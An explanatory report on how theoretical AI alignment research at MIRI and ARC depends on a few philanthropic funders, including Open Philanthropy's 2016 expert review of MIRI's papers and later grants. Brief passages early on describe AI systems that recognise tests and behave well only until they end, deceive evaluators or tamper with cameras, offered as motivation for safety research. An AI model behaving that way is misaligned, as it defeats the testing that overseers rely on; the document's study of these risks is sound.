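# How theoretical AI alignment research depends on a few philanthropic funders

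## What is theoretical alignment research, and why does it depend on gifts?

Theoretical alignment research uses mathematics, computer science and philosophy to work out what it would take for very capable AI systems to do what people intend. It mainly produces definitions, theorems and arguments. Empirical alignment researchers, a larger group, train, test or inspect existing AI models. Two American nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), have done much of the theoretical work. Both have relied almost entirely on gifts, mostly from a few very rich donors and the grantmakers who distribute those donors' money.

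The case for theoretical research starts from a limit of testing. Developers learn what a model will do mainly by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. A future system may meet inputs unlike any in the test, or may recognise the test and behave well only until it ends. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is a guess, and Christiano has a stake in it as the head of ARC. Christiano also says that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that developers could still push existing methods much harder than they do.

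Theorists want guarantees or explanations that would still hold after such a breakdown. ARC says its researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm as soon as they can tell any plausible story about how it eventually fails. They can therefore reject most ideas without building anything. ARC acknowledges that this method may miss strategies that would work because real networks have helpful structure. A year of such work may produce a definition, a proof or a good reason to give up on an idea, none of which is a product.

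### Agent foundations: betting on a digit of pi

The older of the two main programmes, agent foundations, began at MIRI. Its goal is to describe mathematically how an agent should reason and act when it is part of its world and cannot compute everything. Textbook models of rationality usually assume an agent that stands outside its environment and sees every consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's researchers dropped those assumptions and asked how an agent should choose when the world contains predictions of its choice, how it could trust a successor more capable than itself, and how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics.

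*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the clearest example of the mathematical question, which is to find digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth, even though the answer isn't random. It has a definite value, but nobody has the computing power to find it. An agent that had to bet on the digit would presumably use the same probabilities.

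Standard probability theory does not allow this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a long technical paper from MIRI, shows the difficulty with a nearer digit, the 87,653rd. Suppose it is a 7. In ordinary logic, every statement implies any true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit is a 7". The laws of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfectly coherent agent must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before it has calculated anything.

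Garrabrant and colleagues replace perfect coherence with a weaker test, which they describe as a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow theorem prover settles more sentences as the days pass, and traders, which are computer programs, place bets based on the prices. The agent passes the test, and counts as a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profit from it at bounded risk. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its bets grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

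If the agent keeps pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at five cents, for one distant digit after another, a trader can exploit that price without knowing anything about pi. It buys a share, waits for the theorem prover to settle the digit, and buys again. If the digits contain no pattern that an efficient program could spot, about one share in ten pays a dollar, so the trader gains five cents a share on average. It never risks more than a fixed sum, and its winnings grow without limit. If the agent kept pricing the shares at twenty cents, a trader could profit by selling them. A logical inductor's price therefore has to approach ten cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sequences of claims that look random to efficient observers.

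The paper gives an algorithm that passes this test. It simulates all the efficient traders, pools them into one large trader with a weight for each, and then looks for prices at which the pooled trader has no bet to make. Such prices always exist if each trader's bets change smoothly as prices change. The smoothness condition also deals with an old kind of paradox, such as the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below fifty cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at fifty cents, no price would be stable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment of the same idea, states that for any theorem-proving process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

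Garrabrant and colleagues meant this work to help alignment by giving engineers a reference point. A capable AI system would have to use approximations to reason about computer programs, its own beliefs and its own effects on the world. Engineers could build such a system more reliably if they could relate those approximations to an ideal method known to behave well, much as they relate some practical learning methods to Bayesian inference. Garrabrant and colleagues thought neither existing ideal would work, because formal logic is poorly suited to reasoning about oneself and probability theory to unfinished calculations. Their precedent was Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but its method of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning.

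The precedent shows that an impractical theory can pay off, but not that this one will. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It runs extremely slowly, and users can't direct it to work on a chosen question. Its good properties hold only in the limit, with no usable bound on how long that takes, so it guarantees nothing about any particular digit on any particular day. A company with a system to ship in 2016 had no use for it, but computer scientists outside MIRI did take notice. Scott Aaronson described it in his blog post *Stuff That’s Happened* as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures", and a reviewer whom the grantmaker Open Philanthropy consulted rated it very highly.

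### Heuristic arguments: noticing a shared bit

ARC mainly studies neural networks themselves. Its basic tool is the heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate of a mathematical quantity that is not a proof and can be revised when someone notices new structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds such estimates on one default rule, which is to multiply the separate chances of two events to estimate the chance that both happen, if nobody knows of any relation between them.

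A small example shows the rule and its correction. Let a, b and c be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. Let X be the event that a and b are both 1, and let Y be the event that b and c are both 1. Each event has probability 1/4, so without knowing how they are related, it is sensible to multiply and estimate the probability of both at 1/16. But X and Y both depend on b, and they happen together exactly when all three bits are 1. This new argument doubles the estimate to 1/8, which is the correct probability.

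Covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, gives a way to reach 1/8 without listing all the outcomes. The missing 1/16 is the covariance of X and Y. It comes entirely from b, and it equals the variance of b (1/4) times the averages of a and c (1/2 each). Christiano and colleagues describe a procedure that makes this kind of correction at each step of a large calculation, carrying averages and covariances forward to the next. A more elaborate version, cumulant propagation, also tracks relations among three or more quantities. The corrections can be large even in tiny cases. In one three-input circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, the plain multiplication rule gives about 0.47 where the true probability is 0.25, again because two parts of the circuit share an input.

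Number theorists have long reasoned this way. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Accounting for known correlations between the two raises the estimate by about 30 percent. But assuming independence also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs x and x + 1, and that with probability 1 they never run out. This is badly wrong, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Nothing in the original estimate shows the error, so a person has to notice it.

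Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that does this reliably. Their proposed "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and not changing its answer when it receives the same argument twice. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, can give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z, cumulant propagation assumes it is zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 7.2, or −1.2, although a square is never negative. Rounding the answer up to zero would hide the error and discard the information that went into the estimate.

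They also found that, for some quantities, a dishonest advocate can mislead even a good estimator by choosing which true arguments to present. Having two advocates argue opposite sides does not always prevent this. This matters because the method is meant for systems that might deceive.

This is relevant to AI because a neural network is also a calculation, though a huge one. Christiano and colleagues hoped for two uses, but did not present either as straightforward. The first is to estimate the chance of failures too rare to show up in tests. The second is to tell when a model's behaviour is the same but its causes are different. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because it expects a smiling person in the room, or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera.

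ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the first use. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. The combined chance is one in 10¹⁸, so a tester running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. If the tester knows about the three conditions, they can measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Real networks will not split so neatly, and ARC expects their structure to be too complicated for any person to follow. It therefore wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can read, possibly as long as the network itself. Most research on the insides of neural networks aims instead at explanations that people can understand.

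ARC is looking for what it calls mechanistic explanations, which are derived from a network's internal computation rather than from samples of its outputs. Suppose that a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, and that the network then returns 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tried. A statistician would conclude that the average is near 1, but a mechanistic estimator would count those hundred results and keep its guess of 0 for every other input, because it has no structural reason to treat the hundred as typical. ARC accepts this odd result because it conjectures that if the network really does always return 1, a short explanation exists and the estimator only needs to receive it. The whole programme depends on this conjecture.

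In 2026 ARC had a first solid success. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of simple networks without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. These networks had random weights and were untrained. The method leaves out kinds of relation that training can make important, and ARC now plans to record such structure as training creates it.

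Smaller groups and individuals pursue other agendas. Vanessa Kosoy began the learning-theoretic agenda to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and machines and can define what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. John Wentworth started the work on natural abstractions, which is about how learners form concepts and when one learner's concepts translate into another's. Researchers working on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety procedure would achieve its stated aim in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity.

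### Why buyers are scarce

Economists have a standard explanation for why companies underfund research of this general kind. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), observed that basic research often proves useful in unforeseen areas. A company that pays for it bears the whole cost but collects only the part of the benefit that falls within its own business. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. He concluded that a market economy will underinvest in research, most of all in basic research, and that governments or other bodies that don't need to make a profit have to make up the difference.

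Theoretical alignment research fits this account closely. MIRI published logical induction in full, and ARC put the code for its random-network estimates online, so any developer can use either without paying. Keeping such work secret would raise its price but defeat its purpose, because a method for preventing catastrophe does the most good when every developer adopts it. Most of the people it would protect are not customers of any AI company. The benefit is also remote and uncertain. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

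The same economic argument applies to much of pure mathematics, but pure mathematicians don't depend on gifts from a few donors. Governments pay them, largely through universities, and rely on other mathematicians to judge whose work is good. The economic argument explains why companies don't pay for alignment theory. It depends on philanthropists because, in addition, few people are able to referee the work and researchers in established disciplines don't regard its questions as theirs.

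Christiano and colleagues knew of very little earlier work on formalising heuristic arguments. The closest they had found was a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. Two years later, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) added only a little to the list. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a 2025 catalogue of AI safety research, puts the number of people working on ARC's problem at one to ten full-time equivalents. A funder who wanted an independent opinion would have trouble finding an expert outside ARC.

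The vocabulary is unsettled too. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the central word in its programme, and relies on its researchers' shared sense of what qualifies. *AlgZoo* is ARC's collection of tiny networks, and ARC's researchers more or less understand only some of the smallest. ARC suggests there that one likely reason so few people attempt full explanations is confusion over what "explanation" means. One researcher spent about three months at ARC and admired the people and much of their work, but still came away rejecting the underlying agenda "on a very basic level", as *steelmanning heuristic arguments* describes. An outside committee cannot easily tell whether the field is young or its question is badly posed.

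Outsiders were more receptive to logical induction because it came with theorems. Even so, the people discussing it under Yuan's article had very different interests. Yuan hoped the work might help explain the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians make about conjectures. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, wanted to know what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, and thought analogy was central. One reply said that his question probably belonged to cognitive science, and that the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think. Corfield also remarked drily that British academics must now show "impact", which officially means some benefit "beyond academia". It would have been hard to show such a benefit from logical induction.

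Companies do pay for some alignment research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano was the lead author of a 2017 paper that helped establish the method, with alignment as a motive. The method also made models much more pleasant to use, so a company can see a return on it within months. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

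One reader who replied to Christiano's announcement went further, arguing that most of what is called alignment research is really reinforcement learning of this sort, and that today's models behave much as they would if developers had only wanted economically useful abilities. That view of the field is contested, but it is hard to fault as an account of what companies have a reason to pay for. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names 29 people in its entry on Google's safety research, which Google funds itself, and four in its entry on heuristic explanations, the problem ARC works on. Both lists are partial, but the difference in scale is clear.

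### The funders

Four funders recur in the history of this research. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, on the advice of several independent recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individual researchers. The Alignment Project, a newer grant fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines public money with contributions from philanthropists and companies.

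## Who paid for agent foundations at MIRI, and how did its largest funder judge the work?

Few of the donors who supported agent foundations at MIRI tied their money to a particular project. Until 2015 most of the money came from a few hundred individuals. Open Philanthropy then became the largest funder, and between 2016 and 2020 it awarded MIRI about $14.6 million in general support, which MIRI could spend on anything within its mission. In 2021 two donors gave a total of about $20 million in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning more fully than the other donors did. In 2016 it asked a dozen experts to read MIRI's papers, decided against the large grant it had been considering, and published its reasons.

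### Where the money came from

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for some years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy dates MIRI's turn to technical research to 2013, the year MIRI took its present name. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists gifts of $526,316 in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. By comparison, MIRI spent $947,787 in total in 2014, according to the tax filing on Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes such documents. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an earlier backer, stopped giving in 2015. Contributions still rose 28 percent that year, to $1,584,109, before Open Philanthropy had made MIRI any grant.

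About 60 percent of the 2015 money came through two public appeals. The summer appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 (Soares, 2015). Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had told donors that with $250,000 MIRI could add one to three researchers to a very small team, with $500,000 it could grow to ten core researchers, and with $6 million it could start a second team on a different approach. Donations passed the $500,000 level but fell far short of the next, which was $1.5 million. MIRI (2015) credited medium-sized donors for the success, since many more people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 than in earlier drives.

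In the same year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, granted MIRI $250,000 over three years specifically for agent foundations. MIRI also administered two smaller grants from the institute, one for a forecasting project and one for work on self-reference in proof-checking software. Elon Musk had put $10 million into the programme behind these grants and Open Philanthropy had added $1.2 million, so a little of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached MIRI a year before Open Philanthropy first gave it a direct grant.

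MIRI received $2,285,200 from 571 funders in 2016, according to its *2016 in review* (2017). Open Philanthropy gave the most, $500,000, and one individual, Blake Borgeson, gave $300,000. Together they supplied 35 percent of the year's income. But MIRI also kept most of its earlier support, retaining 89 percent of the dollar value of its 2015 donors' giving, compared with an average of 46 percent for American charities.

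MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) calls 2017 the organisation's best fundraising year up to then and credits Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency boom. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, in May, and Open Philanthropy paid $1.25 million in October. A December appeal raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, which MIRI noted was twice its highest target. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, made the largest gift, $763,970. MIRI's *January 2018 newsletter* (2018) names two bitcoin investors and three poker players among the other large donors.

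The table compares Open Philanthropy's funding with MIRI's income and spending. The 2017 income figure is the sum of the three amounts just mentioned, so the true total was probably somewhat higher.

| Year | MIRI's income | MIRI's spending | From Open Philanthropy | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.13 million | $0.95 million | none | 0 |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million | none directly | 0 |
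| 2016 | $2.29 million | $1.8–2.0 million (forecast) | $0.5 million | 22% |
| 2017 | at least $4.76 million | not known | $1.25 million (first part of a $3.75 million grant) | at most 26% |
| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $7.70 million awarded | unclear |
| 2021 | $25.56 million | $6.81 million | no new grant | 0 |

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it now aimed to support about half of MIRI's annual budget. At $1.25 million a year, that implies a budget of $2.5 million, when MIRI had been spending about $2 million. Open Philanthropy provided only about a quarter of MIRI's income over 2016 and 2017 together, because other donors were giving MIRI more than it could spend at once. MIRI could put the surplus into reserves. Losing a funder that covers half of an organisation's costs therefore would not always halve its work, at least for a year or two.

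MIRI probably counted part of the 2020 grant in another year. If it had booked the whole grant in 2020, all other donors together would have given about $136,000 that year, which is implausible for an organisation with hundreds of donors. The table omits 2018 and 2019. Two Open Philanthropy grants overlapped in 2019, and if both were paid out evenly, they came to about $2.6 million that year.

None of these figures covers agent foundations alone. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research programme, closer to ordinary machine learning, and by 2018 it was recruiting engineers. General support paid for this work as well as agent foundations. The money that certainly went to agent foundations is the Future of Life Institute's $250,000 and whatever part of its general income MIRI spent on its theorists.

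### The 2016 assessment

Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for years but still found its research difficult to evaluate. MIRI worked outside academia, and its questions often didn't belong to any established subfield. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant, Nick Beckstead led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, mostly by talking with MIRI's staff.

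Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. It asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Limiting the selection to recent work also avoided a conflict of interest, because some older papers might have involved Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now advising Open Philanthropy.

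One of the five, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, bears on programs that update themselves. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and each new version must do the same. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply prove that a copy of itself is reliable. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this limit by assuming that certain enormous infinite sets exist, each of which allows one more update. They built the construction in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs.

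Two more papers addressed the problem of assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims, for which MIRI later developed a method called logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* presented a method that respects logical relations, so that if two claims exclude each other, their probabilities add up to no more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* presented one that respects observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi.

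The second of these methods has to learn from answers that arrive late, because longer calculations take longer to finish. A reviewer showed that if the answer to question n arrives about eⁿ steps late, only about 14 answers are in after a million questions, and no method can tell which of several competing predictors to trust. The paper therefore assumes that one of the available predictors is the best possible, and proves that the method eventually performs as well as that predictor.

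Vanessa Kosoy had contributed an unfinished draft that approached similar questions using computational complexity theory. The fifth item was logical induction itself, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, and two later co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four read each written paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews, two for each paper except the one on HOL, for which Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone with the right background. Logical induction had no outside reviewer because MIRI had asked for the result to be kept secret until it was published. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews.

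Outside reviewers judged whether the results were sound, new and difficult, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers judged how much the results advanced MIRI's agenda and to what extent more work of this kind would reduce the danger from AI. The advisers and staff then spent a day discussing what they had read.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects the reports on the three completed papers. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper was enthusiastic and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer considered the result an important milestone, although nobody had yet tried it on a self-updating program. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of,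 but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics, so they would rarely face a difficulty that affects systems that prove theorems.

*Inductive Coherence* did worse. One outside reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and suspected that a user who stopped it early would have no general way to tell how close the current estimate was to the final one. That would be a weakness in a theory meant for reasoners with limited time. An adviser objected that the paper about delays had assumed away the hard part, because if a predictor that does well on short calculations must also do well on long ones, it follows easily that a learner can rely on it.

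Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Reviewers had found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of the HOL paper. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together matched what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be substantially faster. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, came from deep learning within 20 years.

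Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research but still gave it $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Because of those doubts, it decided against a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money partly because it doubted its own verdict. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, few people were qualified to judge the work, and conventional funders were unlikely to step in if the verdict was wrong. Other reasons had little to do with the five results. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values in detail as early as 2001, it drew technical people into the field, and its newer machine learning programme might turn out better. Its senior staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy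 thought some payment was due for that. However, Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

Open Philanthropy thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. It chose the amount it felt would best signal its attitude, which was about what it expected to give a strong academic, though not one of the strongest. So the review decided whether MIRI could grow quickly. MIRI's survival did not depend on it, since MIRI had between $2.4 and $2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's spending.

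The published criticism also does not seem to have driven many other donors away. Excluding Open Philanthropy's grant, MIRI's 2016 income was $1.79 million, 13 percent more than in 2015 and near the middle of the range MIRI had forecast. The autumn appeal opened soon after the reviews came out and fell about $154,000 short of its $750,000 target, but supporters gave about $430,000 in December without a formal appeal. Dewey and Beckstead themselves were among those who publicly recommended MIRI to donors that season.

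### How far could the readers judge it?

The outside reviewers disagreed widely, even about matters within their competence. Open Philanthropy asked each of them how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. For the paper on delayed answers, one said that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus another month or two to write out a correct proof, since the published one had gaps. On *Inductive Coherence*, one outside reviewer left the question blank and the other said they could not judge. The adviser who reviewed it said they could be wrong about its relevance, and that one "very possible" reason was that they had misunderstood the result.

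A more serious weakness is that the outside reviewers never saw the best result, logical induction. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested because the obvious way of respecting logic and the obvious way of respecting patterns turned out to be incompatible. Logical induction does both at once. The reviewers read the two preliminary papers separately, without the result that showed why they mattered. Both sides contributed to this, since MIRI asked for confidentiality and Open Philanthropy went ahead on its own schedule.

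The advisers also had research interests of their own. The one who reviewed the paper on delays listed some better approaches to reasoning with limited computing power. Most of the work on the list was by Christiano or Steinhardt, both members of the panel, and the reviewer acknowledged that it was "a very biased sampling". The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* gave an example of good research in the area, a recent fix to a popular learning algorithm that overestimates how well it will do. Soares did not dispute the value of that work, but answered that the machine learning field would do it anyway, so a small nonprofit could add more elsewhere.

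Favouring its own kind of work does not fully explain the panel's judgement. Christiano had thought about these questions longest and was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, but it might equally have come from having worked with MIRI's researchers. So few people are qualified that a funder can hardly find one who understands the work well and has no stake in it.

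MIRI had also predicted the outcome. Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares for odds on how the outside reviewers would rate each paper, and Soares included his odds in the published reply.

| Paper | Soares's odds of "bad", "meh" and "good" | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20%, 60%, 20% | two unexcited reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* (delayed answers) | 35%, 57%, 8% | two unfavourable reviews, one reporting gaps in the proof |
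| Kosoy's draft | 40%, 35%, 25% | very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25%, 65%, 10% | one strongly favourable review |

MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for long discussions. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence of the research's quality. Soares gave *Inductive Coherence* an 80 percent chance of a "bad" or "meh" review. For illustration, we can use that figure for good research and assume that poor research would get such a review 95 percent of the time. A reader who initially thought the research equally likely to be good or poor would then lower their confidence that it was good from 50 percent to about 46 after the unfavourable reviews, if the two reviewers were likely to react alike.

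A group producing poor research could say the same in advance, but Soares's odds were specific enough to check. They were fairly accurate for the two papers about probability and inaccurate for the HOL paper. Soares had thought a "good" rating unlikely for that paper, yet an outsider saw its merits at once without a long briefing from MIRI. The paper was in a specialty whose experts already cared about proof-checking software. Soares also said serious technical flaws would surprise him. When a reviewer reported gaps in the proof about delays, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications to fill the gaps.

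Settling even a narrow point could take a lot of work. One outside reviewer asked why the paper on delays had not used the standard method, which weights each forecaster by its past record. Soares had predicted this complaint and replied that the paper contains an example in which the method fails. In the example, a single coin toss fixes the answers to a long batch of questions, and nobody learns any of them until the batch is over. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always says "heads" ends the batch with an excellent record by luck. The standard method then gives more weight to that forecaster than to the one that correctly said the chances were even. The other outside reviewer had examined the same example and doubted that it justified abandoning the usual measure of performance. Soares answered only one of the two objections in detail.

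Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected to grading the work by difficulty. In comments that Open Philanthropy received before the reviews, he argued that the useful ideas in AI safety would probably have very simple cores that make a reader think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a hard proof more often meant that the researchers were still confused. This argument has some merit, because the value of a good definition often lies in somebody having thought of it at all. But if neither difficult mathematics nor expert approval counts as a sign of progress, a funder has to trust the researchers' own opinion or wait. Soares hoped that judging the work would become easier as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

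Better refereeing would not have helped much with the question that mattered most to the grant, which was how useful MIRI's agenda was. Soares traced most of the disagreement with the advisers to two forecasts. MIRI thought it would be much harder than the advisers expected to make very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and it was more confident that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI comes first. A mathematician can check a proof without a view on either forecast. The advisers' low opinion of the agenda's usefulness also depended heavily on what they expected AI to look like, which only later events could test.

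This case suggests that a determined funder could, at considerable cost, get useful expert opinions on whether a theoretical result was correct and original, but not on whether the theory would matter. The clearest opinions came where the theory overlapped with an established discipline. A single case can't show whether Open Philanthropy judged theory more harshly than other research. Its panel read no papers from a rival agenda under the same rules, so nobody knows how early work on training AI from human feedback, for instance, would have fared.

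### The 2017 reversal and after

Open Philanthropy had expected to wait longer before reconsidering, but in October 2017, about a year after its first decision, it recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier grant and close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had refused.

The main new evidence was one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. Open Philanthropy said it took the reviewer so seriously because they cared about AI safety, and because at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning community in general considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's research.

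Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments were still unfavourable, and Open Philanthropy said it remained sceptical of the research's value. But it had become more confident in a weaker claim, that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It is reasonable for a funder that makes long-shot bets to care about that chance. If a project has a 5 percent chance of an enormous benefit, most well-informed people will correctly expect it to fail, and averaging their opinions will make it look like a project with no chance at all. One highly qualified enthusiast's opinion can be a better guide than the average to which kind of project it is.

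The argument is risky because a funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. How much the review should count depends on how many equally qualified people read the logical induction paper and were unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy did not say. One of its three tests also relied on the opinion of its own advisers, so the new reviewer's opinion was not wholly independent of the old panel. However, this reviewer had read different and stronger work than the outsiders saw in 2016, so part of the change of mind was a response to a better result.

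The other reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy was now funding more AI safety work besides MIRI's. In 2016 it had made few grants in the field, and a large one to MIRI might have looked like a special endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more, so it worried less about giving that impression.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant, which it raised that November to $2,652,500. This time the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. In its announcement, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote only that the advantages and disadvantages looked much as they had before. In 2016 it had expected to reassess its support more thoroughly after two years, and to renew only if it saw a stronger case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning programme or some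 other new benefit. The 2019 announcement contains no such reassessment. Pooling judgments has some merit when experts disagree, since no single member can swing the amount as one reviewer had in 2017. But it gives outsiders no argument to examine, and it gives the recipient little idea of what would change the funder's mind.

The largest award, $7,703,750 in general support, came in 2020 and was more than 15 times the first. A separate $150,000 went to a project to retrain people for work in AI safety. The detailed published criticism had come with the smallest general grant.

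For a time, MIRI then depended less on Open Philanthropy's opinion. In May 2021 the investor who had anonymously given $1.01 million in 2017 donated 3,001 units of MKR, a cryptocurrency token, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced both this donation and a surprise gift from Buterin of 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts made up 78 percent of the income in MIRI's tax filing for the year. The anonymous donor had now given MIRI more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants combined.

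Neither gift came with a published assessment of the research. The anonymous donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the money each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. MIRI spent $6.8 million in 2021, so the yearly allowance covered a little over a third of its costs. It finished the year with a surplus of $18.75 million.

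## Why did MIRI close its agent foundations team, and where did the researchers go?

MIRI closed its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. It had enough money to keep the team, but its leaders had lost hope that the research would produce results in time. They wanted to concentrate on persuading governments and the public to halt the development of AI systems smarter than people. The researchers had to find their own funding. Abram Demski, one of the best known, set up a web page for monthly donations while he looked for grants.

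### How research lost its place

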